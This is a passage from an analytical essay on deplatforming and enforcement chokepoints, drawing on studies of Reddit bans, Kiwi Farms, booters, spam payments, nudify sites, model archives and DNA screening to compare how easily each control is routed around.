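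That 80 percent probably overstates how much people changed. The researchers counted words typical of the banned forums, and their "before" figures included posts in those forums, so closing them automatically removed many of the words. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) avoids this problem by excluding the banned forums from its analysis of Reddit's closure of about 2,000 forums in June 2020. The most active members of those forums then wrote 5 to 10 percent more comments elsewhere on Reddit, but affected users' comments contained about 20 percent fewer slurs. These users also used fewer slurs relative to other people in the same discussions, so the drop was not only due to moving to politer forums.

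In this case the activity that moved was less harmful than the original, probably because the remaining forums had moderators and less tolerant members. But a list of slurs misses hateful comments that don't use any, and neither study measured what the same people wrote on other websites. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a lightly moderated copy of Reddit, and doubted that the ban had made the internet as a whole less hateful.

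### Communities that left

Later studies followed communities to other sites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examined r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, and r/Incels, a misogynistic forum, which both set up their own websites. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) followed members of r/fatpeoplehate and r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon conspiracy forum, to Voat.

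The other two cases involved whole sites. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) is about Parler, a social network that Amazon stopped hosting after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) is about Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum that several internet companies tried to force offline in late 2022.

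The table lists activity and toxicity separately. The studies used software to rate toxicity, meaning how hostile or offensive a message is, and the software differed between studies.

| Community | Activity | Toxicity | Matching of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | Daily posts fell 55% at the move | Toxic share of posts about its usual targets rose 42% at the move | By username, about 20% of the new site's users |
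| r/Incels | Daily posts fell 73% at the move | No significant change | By username, about 13% of the new site's users |
| r/fatpeoplehate | Matched members posted less on Voat | Toxic share rose from 29% to 36% | 2,030 usernames |
| r/GreatAwakening | Slightly lower for members who quit Reddit, lower for the rest | Toxic share rose from 21% to 30% | 1,341 usernames |
| Parler | No significant change in use of fringe networks overall | Not measured | Software tracked the same people throughout |
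| Kiwi Farms | Roughly halved | Newcomers 2 to 2.5 times as toxic for two weeks | None across sites |

The falls of 55 and 73 percent occurred when the communities moved, and both new sites then grew. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected 2.95 million posts from the 120 days before r/The_Donald moved and 2.67 million from the 120 days after, a fall of only 10 percent. For r/Incels, the total rose from about 358,000 to 411,000. The Reddit archive has gaps, so the earlier totals may be too low. r/Incels had also been growing fast before its ban, and the protests after the killing of George Floyd probably caused much of the later growth on r/The_Donald's new site.

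The number of people posting fell much further, from about 80,000 to 38,500 for r/The_Donald and from 18,000 to 2,300 for r/Incels. Members who kept their usernames had been unusually active on Reddit, and on average they posted less after moving. The new sites therefore had more posts per person because casual members had left, not because the ban made the remaining members post more.

Toxicity on r/The_Donald's site rose partly for reasons other than the departure of milder members. Among matched members who had posted something toxic both before and after the ban, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32 percent. If the toxic share of all posts rose by 42 percent while the number of posts fell by 55 percent, there would still be about a third fewer toxic posts. But over the whole four months, posts fell by only 10 percent, and an 11 percent rise in the toxic share would offset that. Whether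 the ban appears to have worked can therefore depend on which weeks the evaluator counts.

Commitment seems to matter on Voat too. Monti and colleagues estimate that 32 percent of r/GreatAwakening's members left Reddit altogether and joined Voat, compared with 4 percent of r/fatpeoplehate's. These estimates assume that nearly all the unusual newcomers on Voat came from the banned forums. QAnon believers also had an easier move, because Voat had an established QAnon community by 2018, whereas Voat itself was tiny when r/fatpeoplehate closed in 2015.

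For r/fatpeoplehate, the drop in posting probably outweighed the rise in toxicity. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted 46,750 posts and comments in the matching Voat community in the 90 days after the ban. Chandrasekharan and colleagues' figures for the original forum imply roughly 680,000 per 90 days. If Voat was the main destination, its posts would have to be about 15 times as harmful on average for total harm to stay the same. Even if the archive is missing half of Voat's posts, they would have to be about seven times as harmful.

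Ahmed could not match individuals and warns against treating talk of moving as proof that people moved. After the r/fatpeoplehate ban, the share of messages about moving to Voat fell from 3.8 to 0.6 percent just as the community there was growing fastest.

### Harm to the places that receive them

Newcomers can also change a site for people who were already there. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) examined six Voat forums on ordinary subjects such as gaming and funny pictures. The forums' average toxicity score doubled, from about 0.12 in late 2015 to over 0.24 by mid-2018. Few newcomers became central members, so the researchers think the forums changed because so many newcomers arrived.

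The evidence that Reddit's bans caused this is weak. Tomašević and colleagues could not track people between the sites, and they counted everyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer, including people unconnected to the ban. Toxicity rose gradually, without jumping at the dates of the bans. Over the whole period, Voat's technology forum was barely more toxic than Reddit's. The six Voat forums were also small, with about 1.4 million posts and comments in seven years, compared with 228 million in the matching Reddit forums.

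Parler's users moved between sites that were already permissive. While Parler was offline, their chance of using another fringe network on a given day rose by 11 percentage points on computers and 16 points on phones. This study included people who only read posts, who don't show up in studies of posting. But it covered only 135 Parler users on computers and 209 on phones, so it could have missed a modest fall in their total use of fringe networks. Stricter rules may have achieved more than the shutdown. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that posts became less toxic after Parler tightened its moderation, although some users left for other fringe sites.

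### What the Kiwi Farms figures leave out

Vu and colleagues report that about 87 percent of Kiwi Farms' casual users left, but only half of its core members did. Both figures overstate the departures, because the starting group was everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of them had presumably stopped posting years earlier. Posts and daily users fell by roughly half, which is a better measure.

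The campaign also drew attention to the forum. When Cloudflare dropped it, searches for the forum rose sevenfold and almost 1,500 new people began posting. The newcomers were unusually toxic for a few weeks, then became much like the older members.

None of this measures the harm the forum did to its targets. Members published people's private details and, in one case, made a false report that sent armed police to a woman's home. If a core group organised the harassment while casual users mostly watched and commented, halving the number of posts could have left the harm almost unchanged. A calm message that contains somebody's address may also get a low toxicity score. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether it fell. In 2023 the forum moved mainly to the dark web.

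### Losing the provider's records

Researchers can often still follow a banned community that moves to another public forum, but private channels are harder to study. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) notes that banned users often move to less public services such as Telegram, where researchers have more trouble tracking them. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* describes fringe platforms as weakly regulated and poorly monitored.

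Misuse is even harder to see when the AI model runs on a private computer. When a fraudster uses a hosted model, the provider can notice a pattern, report him and preserve the conversations as evidence. If he switches to a modified open-weight model at home, no provider has a record of what he does. Police may find traces on his devices, but they first need a reason to suspect him.

Suppose 100 fraudsters use a hosted model, and the provider's reports let banks and police stop 30 of them, so 70 succeed. If a ban makes 60 give up and the other 40 switch to a private model, with no provider to report them, all 40 succeed, and the ban has still helped. But if the reports had been stopping 70, only 30 would have succeeded without the ban, so the ban would have made matters worse. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to tell which case applies.

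A provider can reduce the loss by saving evidence and alerting the police before it closes an account. It can also refuse a dangerous request without banning the customer. Anthropic, for example, passes blocked requests to a weaker model that it still monitors.

Investigators lose little when a user leaves a service that nobody was monitoring. AI Forensics found little moderation on Hugging Face, for example, so a user who switches from one of its tools to a home computer probably escapes very little supervision. The operator of a nudify service may keep records but does not want to share them.

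The value of a provider's logs also depends on the type of harm. The victim of a fake nude often learns about it because classmates have seen it, and the logs mainly help prove who made it. If someone is asking a chatbot how to build a bomb, the logs may be the only warning before anyone is hurt.

### Does a smaller audience make up for it?

Obscure channels usually reach fewer people. The 2024 study of banned influencers found that removing them reduced the attention they received across the internet, not just on the platform that banned them. The closure of MrDeepFakes may have had a similar effect.

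Restricting the tool does not affect the audience in this way. A pupil can share a fake made on his own computer in the same group chat as one made with an app, so the relative harm is about 1. It could be higher if the private model is better, or if it produces something worse that a hosted model would have blocked. Harm also depends on who is in the audience. Thirty classmates who know a girl may do her more harm than thousands of strangers do to a film star.

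The benefit of a ban on tools therefore has to come mainly from people who give up. The trade-off is probably worthwhile for casual users, whom a provider's records would rarely help to catch anyway. It is less certain for a determined stalker, who may continue as before without being monitored.

### The cost to lawful users

A control can also block people who were doing nothing wrong. Suppose an image generator receives 10 million requests a month, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its filter stops 900 of those but also refuses 1 percent of the lawful requests, or about 100,000. The filter therefore refuses about 111 lawful requests for each abusive request it stops. If half the blocked abusers get their image elsewhere, it refuses about 222 lawful requests for each abusive image it prevents.

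If a lawful user loses one minute to each mistake, preventing a picture takes almost four hours of other people's time. Most people would probably accept that to prevent a fake nude of a schoolgirl, but perhaps not to prevent a mild insult. The lost time is also spread unevenly, since a security researcher or a novelist writing about abuse may be refused every day while most users never notice the filter.

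Enforcement can reduce lawful use, and that reduction can be mistaken for success. Brown and colleagues found that viewing fell among adults after age checks on pornography sites, so the fall measured lawful activity that the checks discouraged, not protection for children. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, every lawful customer lost the model for more than two weeks.

The loss of lawful speech is harder to measure in minutes. Cloudflare had argued that a court, not public pressure, should decide when it drops a website, but it dropped Kiwi Farms because it considered the threat to life too urgent to wait. Vu and colleagues warn that powers to remove harmful but legal material will lead to overblocking and invite abuse. Members who broke no law may also lose access, usually with less chance to object than they would have in court.

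Lawful users can also move. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no sign that people whose forums Reddit had closed received fewer replies or wrote shorter comments elsewhere, which suggests that many found a reasonable substitute. Security researchers who switch to open-weight models may also find them a reasonable substitute. If many switch, developers have more reason to improve those models, and the improvements would also help the people the filter was meant to stop.

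## Which chokepoints are hardest to route around?

A filter that refuses 222 lawful requests for each picture it prevents is an expensive way to prevent a picture. Another company in the chain might do it more cheaply. Five properties make a chokepoint strong:

- Few suppliers. The number that matters is how many companies could do the job, which may be far more than the number doing it now. Cloudflare serves more than half of the nudify sites in ISD's survey, but a site that it drops can go to a competitor.
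- Slow and costly replacement. A new web address costs a few dollars and takes minutes to set up. A new arrangement for taking card payments can take weeks.
- Legal reach. The company needs offices, assets or customers where a regulator can act, and a law has to cover it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* examined 63 US state laws on sexual deepfakes and found that only five explicitly target technology companies. Most of the others target the people who make or share the pictures.
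- Ability to recognise misuse. A search engine can read a page that offers to undress anyone. A bank may see only a payment to a company with a bland name.
- Low cost to lawful users. Payment companies often refuse legal sex work along with abuse. In 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, an official of an adult-industry trade association says that nearly a quarter of the workers and businesses in its survey reported a ban from Stripe, a large payment processor.

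A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, search engines are few and can recognise nudify sites, but someone who already knows a site's address doesn't need a search engine to reach it.

### The cheapest way to block every route

Even a strong chokepoint achieves little if people can easily get around it. The minimum cut, a concept from network theory, is the least burdensome set of layers whose removal blocks every route. Suppose a pupil has four ways to get a nudified picture. The invented numbers below represent the total burden of blocking these requests at each layer, including enforcement and the harm to lawful users.

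```
App:      app store (3)          -> web host (8)  -> picture
Website:  search engine (4)      -> web host (8)  -> picture
Bot:      messaging app (5)      -> web host (8)  -> picture
Local:    model-sharing site (6) -> home computer -> picture
```

The app, the website and the bot all send the photograph to a server, so they share the web host. Nobody can make the pupil's own computer refuse, so it has no price. The problem is to choose a set of layers S that

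minimises the sum of the costs of the layers in S, provided that every route contains at least one layer in S.

The minimum cut is the web host and the model-sharing site. Blocking both closes all four routes, with a total weight of 8 + 6 = 14. Blocking the app store, search engine, messaging app and model-sharing site also closes all four, but the total weight is 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18. The app store has the lowest weight in the diagram, but it isn't in the minimum cut because blocking the web host also blocks the app.

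The answer depends on how easily operators can change hosts. An order to one hosting company might cost very little, but the cost of 8 has to cover every host that would accept the operator's business. If that cost rose to 15, the first option would cost 21, and blocking the app store, search engine, messaging app and model-sharing site would be cheaper.

If the pupil has already downloaded a model, he can run it on his home computer, and no combination of enforcement layers can block every route. Regulators can then only try to close the routes that most people use.

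### Banks and spam

The best evidence on payments comes from sellers of counterfeit medicines and software who advertised through spam. To accept Visa or Mastercard, a seller needs a merchant account with a bank that receives the money. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) cite their earlier finding that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam they studied. They had suggested targeting the bank accounts because spammers could replace a lost web address in minutes.

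Companies whose products were being counterfeited tried to get the sellers cut off by their banks. An investigator bought something from a seller's site, the card network worked out which bank had received the money, and the bank faced fines if it kept the seller as a customer. McCoy and colleagues bought from 40 sales programmes over two years, so they could see what each programme did after it lost an account. The table covers accounts that had stopped working, including those that had not drawn a complaint.

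| Next purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The last row hardly differs, so complaints mostly made sellers change banks. But the table starts from accounts that had already closed, so it leaves out the main effect of a complaint, which was to close the account, usually within 30 days. Changing banks was also expensive. Banks commonly hold back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and a seller who loses the account will probably lose that money too. In many cases this was more than $1 million.

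Complaints worked better against counterfeit software than against medicines. After a complaint, 6 of 16 software accounts were not replaced, compared with 8 of 44 that drew no complaint. For medicines, 4 of 32 accounts were not replaced after a complaint, compared with 26 of 141 that drew none, so complaints did not make a medicine seller more likely to stop. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because it targeted every programme and went after each new account as soon as it appeared. Even banks that specialised in risky customers then had no reason to take the business. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for this software), and a week later that all the programmes had closed.

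These numbers are small, and the researchers tracked sellers, not customers. A customer who could no longer buy a cheap counterfeit program may have downloaded a pirated copy for free.

Sellers who survived tried to block investigators' test purchases. Some medicine sellers phoned new customers or asked them for a scan of a driving licence. This also drove away real customers, and one marketer complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through. Evasion of the card networks' rules has since become more organised. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment middlemen who share blacklists of suspected investigators.

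Like the medicine sellers, nudify businesses pay people commission to bring in customers, sometimes at about the same rate. A nudify site that required a driving licence would presumably lose most of its younger customers.

### PayPal and the booters

Booters, the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, once relied mainly on PayPal for payments. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how researchers began sending PayPal the details of booters' accounts in 2014 and tracked 23 booters that had been able to take PayPal at least half the time over the previous six weeks.

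PayPal froze the accounts and the money in them, and searched for others on its own. The average life of a booter's PayPal account fell from 7.8 days to 3.1. The share of time that booters couldn't accept PayPal rose from about 20 percent to 63 percent. Seven of the 23 booters closed, and most of the rest added Bitcoin or another payment method. Two avoided long interruptions by using new PayPal accounts, 22 for one and 17 for the other.

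There was no comparison group, and booters often close for other reasons, so PayPal's action may not have caused all seven closures. Several operators did blame PayPal, though. Many of those who stayed in business kept opening PayPal accounts after losing money in earlier ones, which would have made no sense if their customers had been equally happy to pay in Bitcoin.

The study didn't measure attacks, and the effect on payments could not be repeated indefinitely. Vu and colleagues note that such interventions have since pushed booters from cards to cryptocurrency. Payment companies therefore had much less of the market left to cut off by the time of the 2022 seizures.

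### Payments for AI tools

Civitai, a legitimate company with investors, had more to lose than a booter. It lost its card processor in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. From 23 May, users could not pay by card for memberships or for the site currency they spend on making images. Civitai banned models of real people the same month, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a competitor, Tensor.Art, also restricted sexual and celebrity models.

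In an October announcement, Civitai (2025) described a separate site that accepts card payments and avoids sexual content, while the original site still allowed it. Payment companies had therefore helped to change the rule on real people, but had only distanced themselves from the rest of the pornography, which continued.

Nudify sites have less reason to compromise, since fake nudes are their whole business. ISD found the names or software of ordinary payment companies on many of the 181 sites it surveyed, including Square on 39, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. It didn't check whether the sites could take payments through these companies, and it found no evidence that the companies knew about the sites' use of their names or software.

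At least 24 sites mentioned cryptocurrency, and ISD thinks the true number is higher. ISD also examined 28 of the busier sites by hand and found that at least four accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app's in-app currency. Users can buy Stars through Apple's and Google's app stores, so a customer can pay for a nudify bot without giving the operator a card number. One site with more than a million visits a month also recruits individuals to take payments through their personal accounts.

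These alternatives are less convenient or less trustworthy than a card, as they were for the booters' customers. But the sites give away one to five pictures, and further pictures cost as little as $1. A pupil who wants a single fake of a classmate may never need to pay. Cutting off payments would affect him only if the operator then earned too little to keep the site running. Nobody has measured how many nudify customers give up when a site stops taking cards.

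Telegram Stars are a promising target for enforcement because only Telegram issues them, and Apple and Google sell many of them through their app stores. Apple and Google presumably can't tell which bot a customer will pay with them, but Telegram can.

### Hosts, domain names and sign-in

Nudify sites' other suppliers are about as concentrated as the spammers' banks were. ISD found that roughly three-quarters of the 181 sites use Cloudflare or the web host Vercel. There are also fewer separate businesses than the number of sites suggests. Among the 28 sites it studied closely, ISD found at least 12 groups that seemed to share an operator, judging by their icons alone. Ten domains shared one address at Vercel.

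These companies are easier to replace than the three banks were, because an operator can quickly rebuild with another host. An operator with several sites can also keep using the others if a host closes one.

Cloudflare helped the police suspend and redirect booters' domains, as did Namecheap, the largest seller of domain names to the sites in ISD's survey. Many of those booters soon returned, but without most of their visitors. A nudify operator who lost a domain would probably also return quickly and have to win back casual customers.

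Losing a protective service matters more to a site that people want to attack. It mattered to Kiwi Farms when Cloudflare dropped it, because opponents were trying to knock the site offline. Nudify sites may have fewer such opponents.

Hosts can readily recognize a site that advertises undressing, because they can read its public pages without examining customers' private data. A general photo editor that will undress someone on request is much harder to spot, and a host that dropped all general photo editors would harm many lawful businesses.

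Sign-in services are the easiest of these layers to route around. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites an audit in which 53 of 85 nudify sites let people log in with a Google account. Indicator (2025) found the same on six of ten leading sites, which together had more than 10 million visits that October. If Google withdrew this option, customers could register with an email address in about a minute, though a few might hesitate to create a password on a site they don't trust. Withdrawing it would be worthwhile mainly because it would hardly inconvenience lawful users.

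### Search engines

Search engines are harder to route around because three of them handle most searches and a site operator can't open a new one. They also bring in at least a quarter of the visits to the ten busiest nudify sites.

Attorneys general from 47 US states wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in 2025, asking them to steer users away from nudify apps. The attorneys general complained that searches for these apps produced direct links and rankings of the best ones, with no warning. ISD found similar rankings in 2026, including one on a website about crochet. Search engines therefore have to deal with articles that promote the apps, as well as removing the apps' own addresses.

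Search engines can remove most booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, from their results. Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests about booters between April and August 2024, and Vu and colleagues report that booters have almost disappeared from search results. They don't estimate how many attacks this prevented. Booters can still advertise in chat channels, and existing customers know where to find them.

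Search engines also have to avoid hiding help from victims. A girl who has just learned that a classmate made a fake picture of her may search for the same words he did. Google could show everyone who searches for those words how to get such a picture removed, along with a warning that making one may be a crime.

### Archives of banned models

Sites that share AI models are a chokepoint for people who want to run one at home, but copies accumulate elsewhere. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight such sites for image models that their makers advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict. They counted 23,947 of these models, including copies, and found that about 12 percent were still available after being banned on the site they came from.

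Much of this depends on one archive with no published content policy. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and a large batch of its models appeared on the archive the next day. Everything Wang and colleagues found on the archive was a copy from another site, so what they call a migration looks more like bulk copying by archivists than a decision by thousands of developers to leave. The number of new prohibited models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

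Most of the models in the count make sexual pictures of fictional characters or copy somebody's intellectual property. Only 935, or 4 percent, imitate real people. The 12 percent figure therefore measures how well banned models survive in general, and it could differ for models used in sexual deepfakes.

The archive is vulnerable because it mainly stores links, and about a quarter of its prohibited models have copies on Hugging Face, which does have a content policy. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 942 collections and only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could remove them all without the archive's cooperation. It would have to look for duplicates, since two of the collections held the same 9,982 files, but software can detect identical files automatically. The archive would still have links to copies on other sites.

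### DNA orders

For some kinds of misuse, a useful chokepoint comes after the person has used the AI. Someone who gets advice from a model about making a dangerous virus still needs biological material, and may try to order DNA from a company that makes it. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work equally well whether the advice came from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

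DNA synthesis takes specialised equipment and skill, so an amateur can't easily avoid using a supplier. Making fake nudes involves no such physical step, which is one reason they are so hard to prevent.

DNA screening has several gaps. It has long been voluntary in most countries, so a customer refused by one company may find another that doesn't check. Companies don't routinely compare their orders, and some laboratories can make short pieces of DNA on their own machines. Screening software is best at recognising sequences that resemble known threats, so AI tools that design new proteins could make it less reliable. Many legitimate researchers also study dangerous viruses, so a match is only a reason to ask more questions.

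Requiring every supplier and machine manufacturer to screen would close the easiest way around screening. It would do less to stop a government with its own laboratories. Displacement is hard to measure here because attempts are rare and a company that refuses an order doesn't learn whether the customer placed it elsewhere.

### Comparing the layers

The table covers the layers in this chain and those discussed earlier. Entries are judgements where nobody has measured how long replacement takes.

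| Layer | Coverage | Time to replace | Main route around | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Training of large models | Weeks for thousands, perhaps never for hundreds of thousands | Smuggling or renting abroad | Moderate, with wide ranges |
| Cloud computing | Customers above a size threshold | Unknown | Front companies, several providers | Weak, since the main rule is new |
| Hosted models | Requests to that provider | Minutes for a new account | Another account or model | Good on returning users, weak on switching |
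| Model-sharing sites | People who don't yet have a copy | About a day for archived models | Archives and other sharing sites | Good on models, none on their users |
| Card payments | Paying customers | Days to weeks | Cryptocurrency, Telegram Stars | Good for spam and booters, weak for nudify tools |
| Web hosts | Nearly all nudify sites, and many apps and bots | Hours to days | Another host | Moderate, from other services |
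| Domain names | One site at a time | About a day | A similar name | Good, from booters |
| Sign-in services | 53 of 85 sites in one audit | Minutes | An email address | None on the effect |
| Search engines | At least 25% of visits to the busiest sites | Slow, as there are few alternatives | Direct links, chat groups | Moderate, mainly from piracy |
| App stores | Unknown | Days for a disguised app | Websites | Weak on where users go |
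| Adverts and social media links | 6% of visits to the busiest sites, perhaps up to a third | Hours for a new account | Search, paid promoters | Weak on where users go |
| Social platforms | Public posts, once the picture exists | Minutes | Private chats, sites that ignore requests | Weak |
| DNA suppliers | Orders from companies that screen | Unknown | Suppliers that don't screen | Very weak on displacement |

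Which of these layers is hardest to get around depends on who is trying. A pupil may give up after a single failed search that would not deter a government.

| Who is trying | Hardest to route around | Next hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | Search engines and app stores | Filters in popular hosted tools | Sign-in services |
| Commercial operators | Card payments | Search engines and adverts | Domain names and sign-in services |
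| State-backed buyers | Advanced chips in large quantities | Large cloud contracts | Anything an individual can buy online |

For casual users, search engines and app stores rank first and filters on the services themselves rank second, though this order is close to a guess. Search engines and app stores affect many tools at once, and someone acting on impulse may give up if they don't find a tool there. But when a popular service itself produces abusive content, as Grok did, a filter on that service matters more than any search result. Payments rank lower for this group because casual users can get pictures for free.

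Card payments are the hardest chokepoint for commercial operators to route around, because these operators can replace a domain in a day but depend on income. This holds only if investigators pursue each new account at every operator, as they did with counterfeit software. If investigators complain only occasionally, operators will probably change banks and carry on, as sellers of medicines did. Search and adverts come next, because being able to take payments is of little use without new customers.

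State-backed buyers can smuggle in a few thousand chips, so chips are the hardest chokepoint to route around only for projects that need far more. Cloud contracts that large are hard to hide from the provider, but the provider may be in a country that doesn't enforce the rules.

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon without a state's help doesn't fit any of these groups. DNA suppliers may be the most important chokepoint for stopping them, since a ban by an AI company can't take back advice they have already received.

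### Acting on several layers at once

Blocking several routes together can stop many more people than the total stopped by blocking each one alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people want to make a fake nude: 35 would use an app, 40 a website, 15 a bot and 10 a model on their own computer. The first three routes are easy, and if one of them closes, 80 percent of its users move to another easy route and the rest give up.

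| Action | People who give up |
|---|---|
| Block apps only | 7 |
| Block websites only | 8 |
| Block bots only | 3 |
| Sum of the three separate actions | 18 |
| Block all three together | 81 |

The last figure assumes that only one in ten of the 90 people who lose an easy route will learn to run a model at home. Each separate block fails mainly because the other two routes stay open, and the combined block closes them.

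The advantage of coordination depends on the remaining route being much harder. If 80 percent of those 90 people were willing to run a model themselves, the combined block would stop only 18, the same total as the separate blocks. Coordination will achieve less as local models become better and simpler to use.

Two actions that block the same route can also prevent less misuse together than the sum of what each would prevent alone. When a host has already shut down an app's server, removing the app from the store prevents almost no further misuse, though it may stop the developer from reviving the app. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore look for routes that are still open before blocking the same route twice.

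The counterfeit software campaign and the British courts' decision to block many piracy sites together are the clearest real examples of the advantage of acting against many targets at once. The timing of enforcement matters as well as the number of targets. PayPal's action gave booters a reason to set up Bitcoin payments, which they could then use whenever another payment company cut them off. If regulators deal with nudify apps this year, payments next year and hosts the year after, operators will have time to prepare for each step.

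Coordination can also make mistakes more harmful. If one company wrongly bans a lawful photo-editing app, the developer can usually find another supplier. But if stores, hosts and payment companies all act on the same list, a mistake could put the developer out of business. Anyone who maintains such a list would need evidence for each entry and a quick way for companies to appeal.

### Where only the local model is left

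ISD found users on 4chan and technical forums sharing guides to making fake nudes with open-weight models on their own computers. This requires no payment or nudify site, so neither card networks nor hosts can interrupt it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) notes that statistics on the pictures are also unlikely to be available, because people download the models and use them locally.

A ban on sharing models does not remove the copies people already have, and there may be many of them. Before Civitai's ban, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 (about 15 percent) were labeled as imitating a real person.

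Many people who use open-weight models still depend on a business. Wang and colleagues found two companies that ran 3,930 of the prohibited models on their own servers, so customers didn't need a powerful computer. They also found 668 models used to advertise a service that made new ones to order and had completed 914 commissions. A pupil who wants a model of a classmate and can't train one might use a service like this. He would have to send photographs of her and probably pay, so a host or payment company could still refuse.

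That leaves people who have a suitable model, a computer that can run it and the skill to use it. No company handles their request, and none handles the picture unless they share it. A platform can remove a picture posted publicly, and the police may be able to trace whoever posted it, but only the recipients can report one sent through an encrypted chat.
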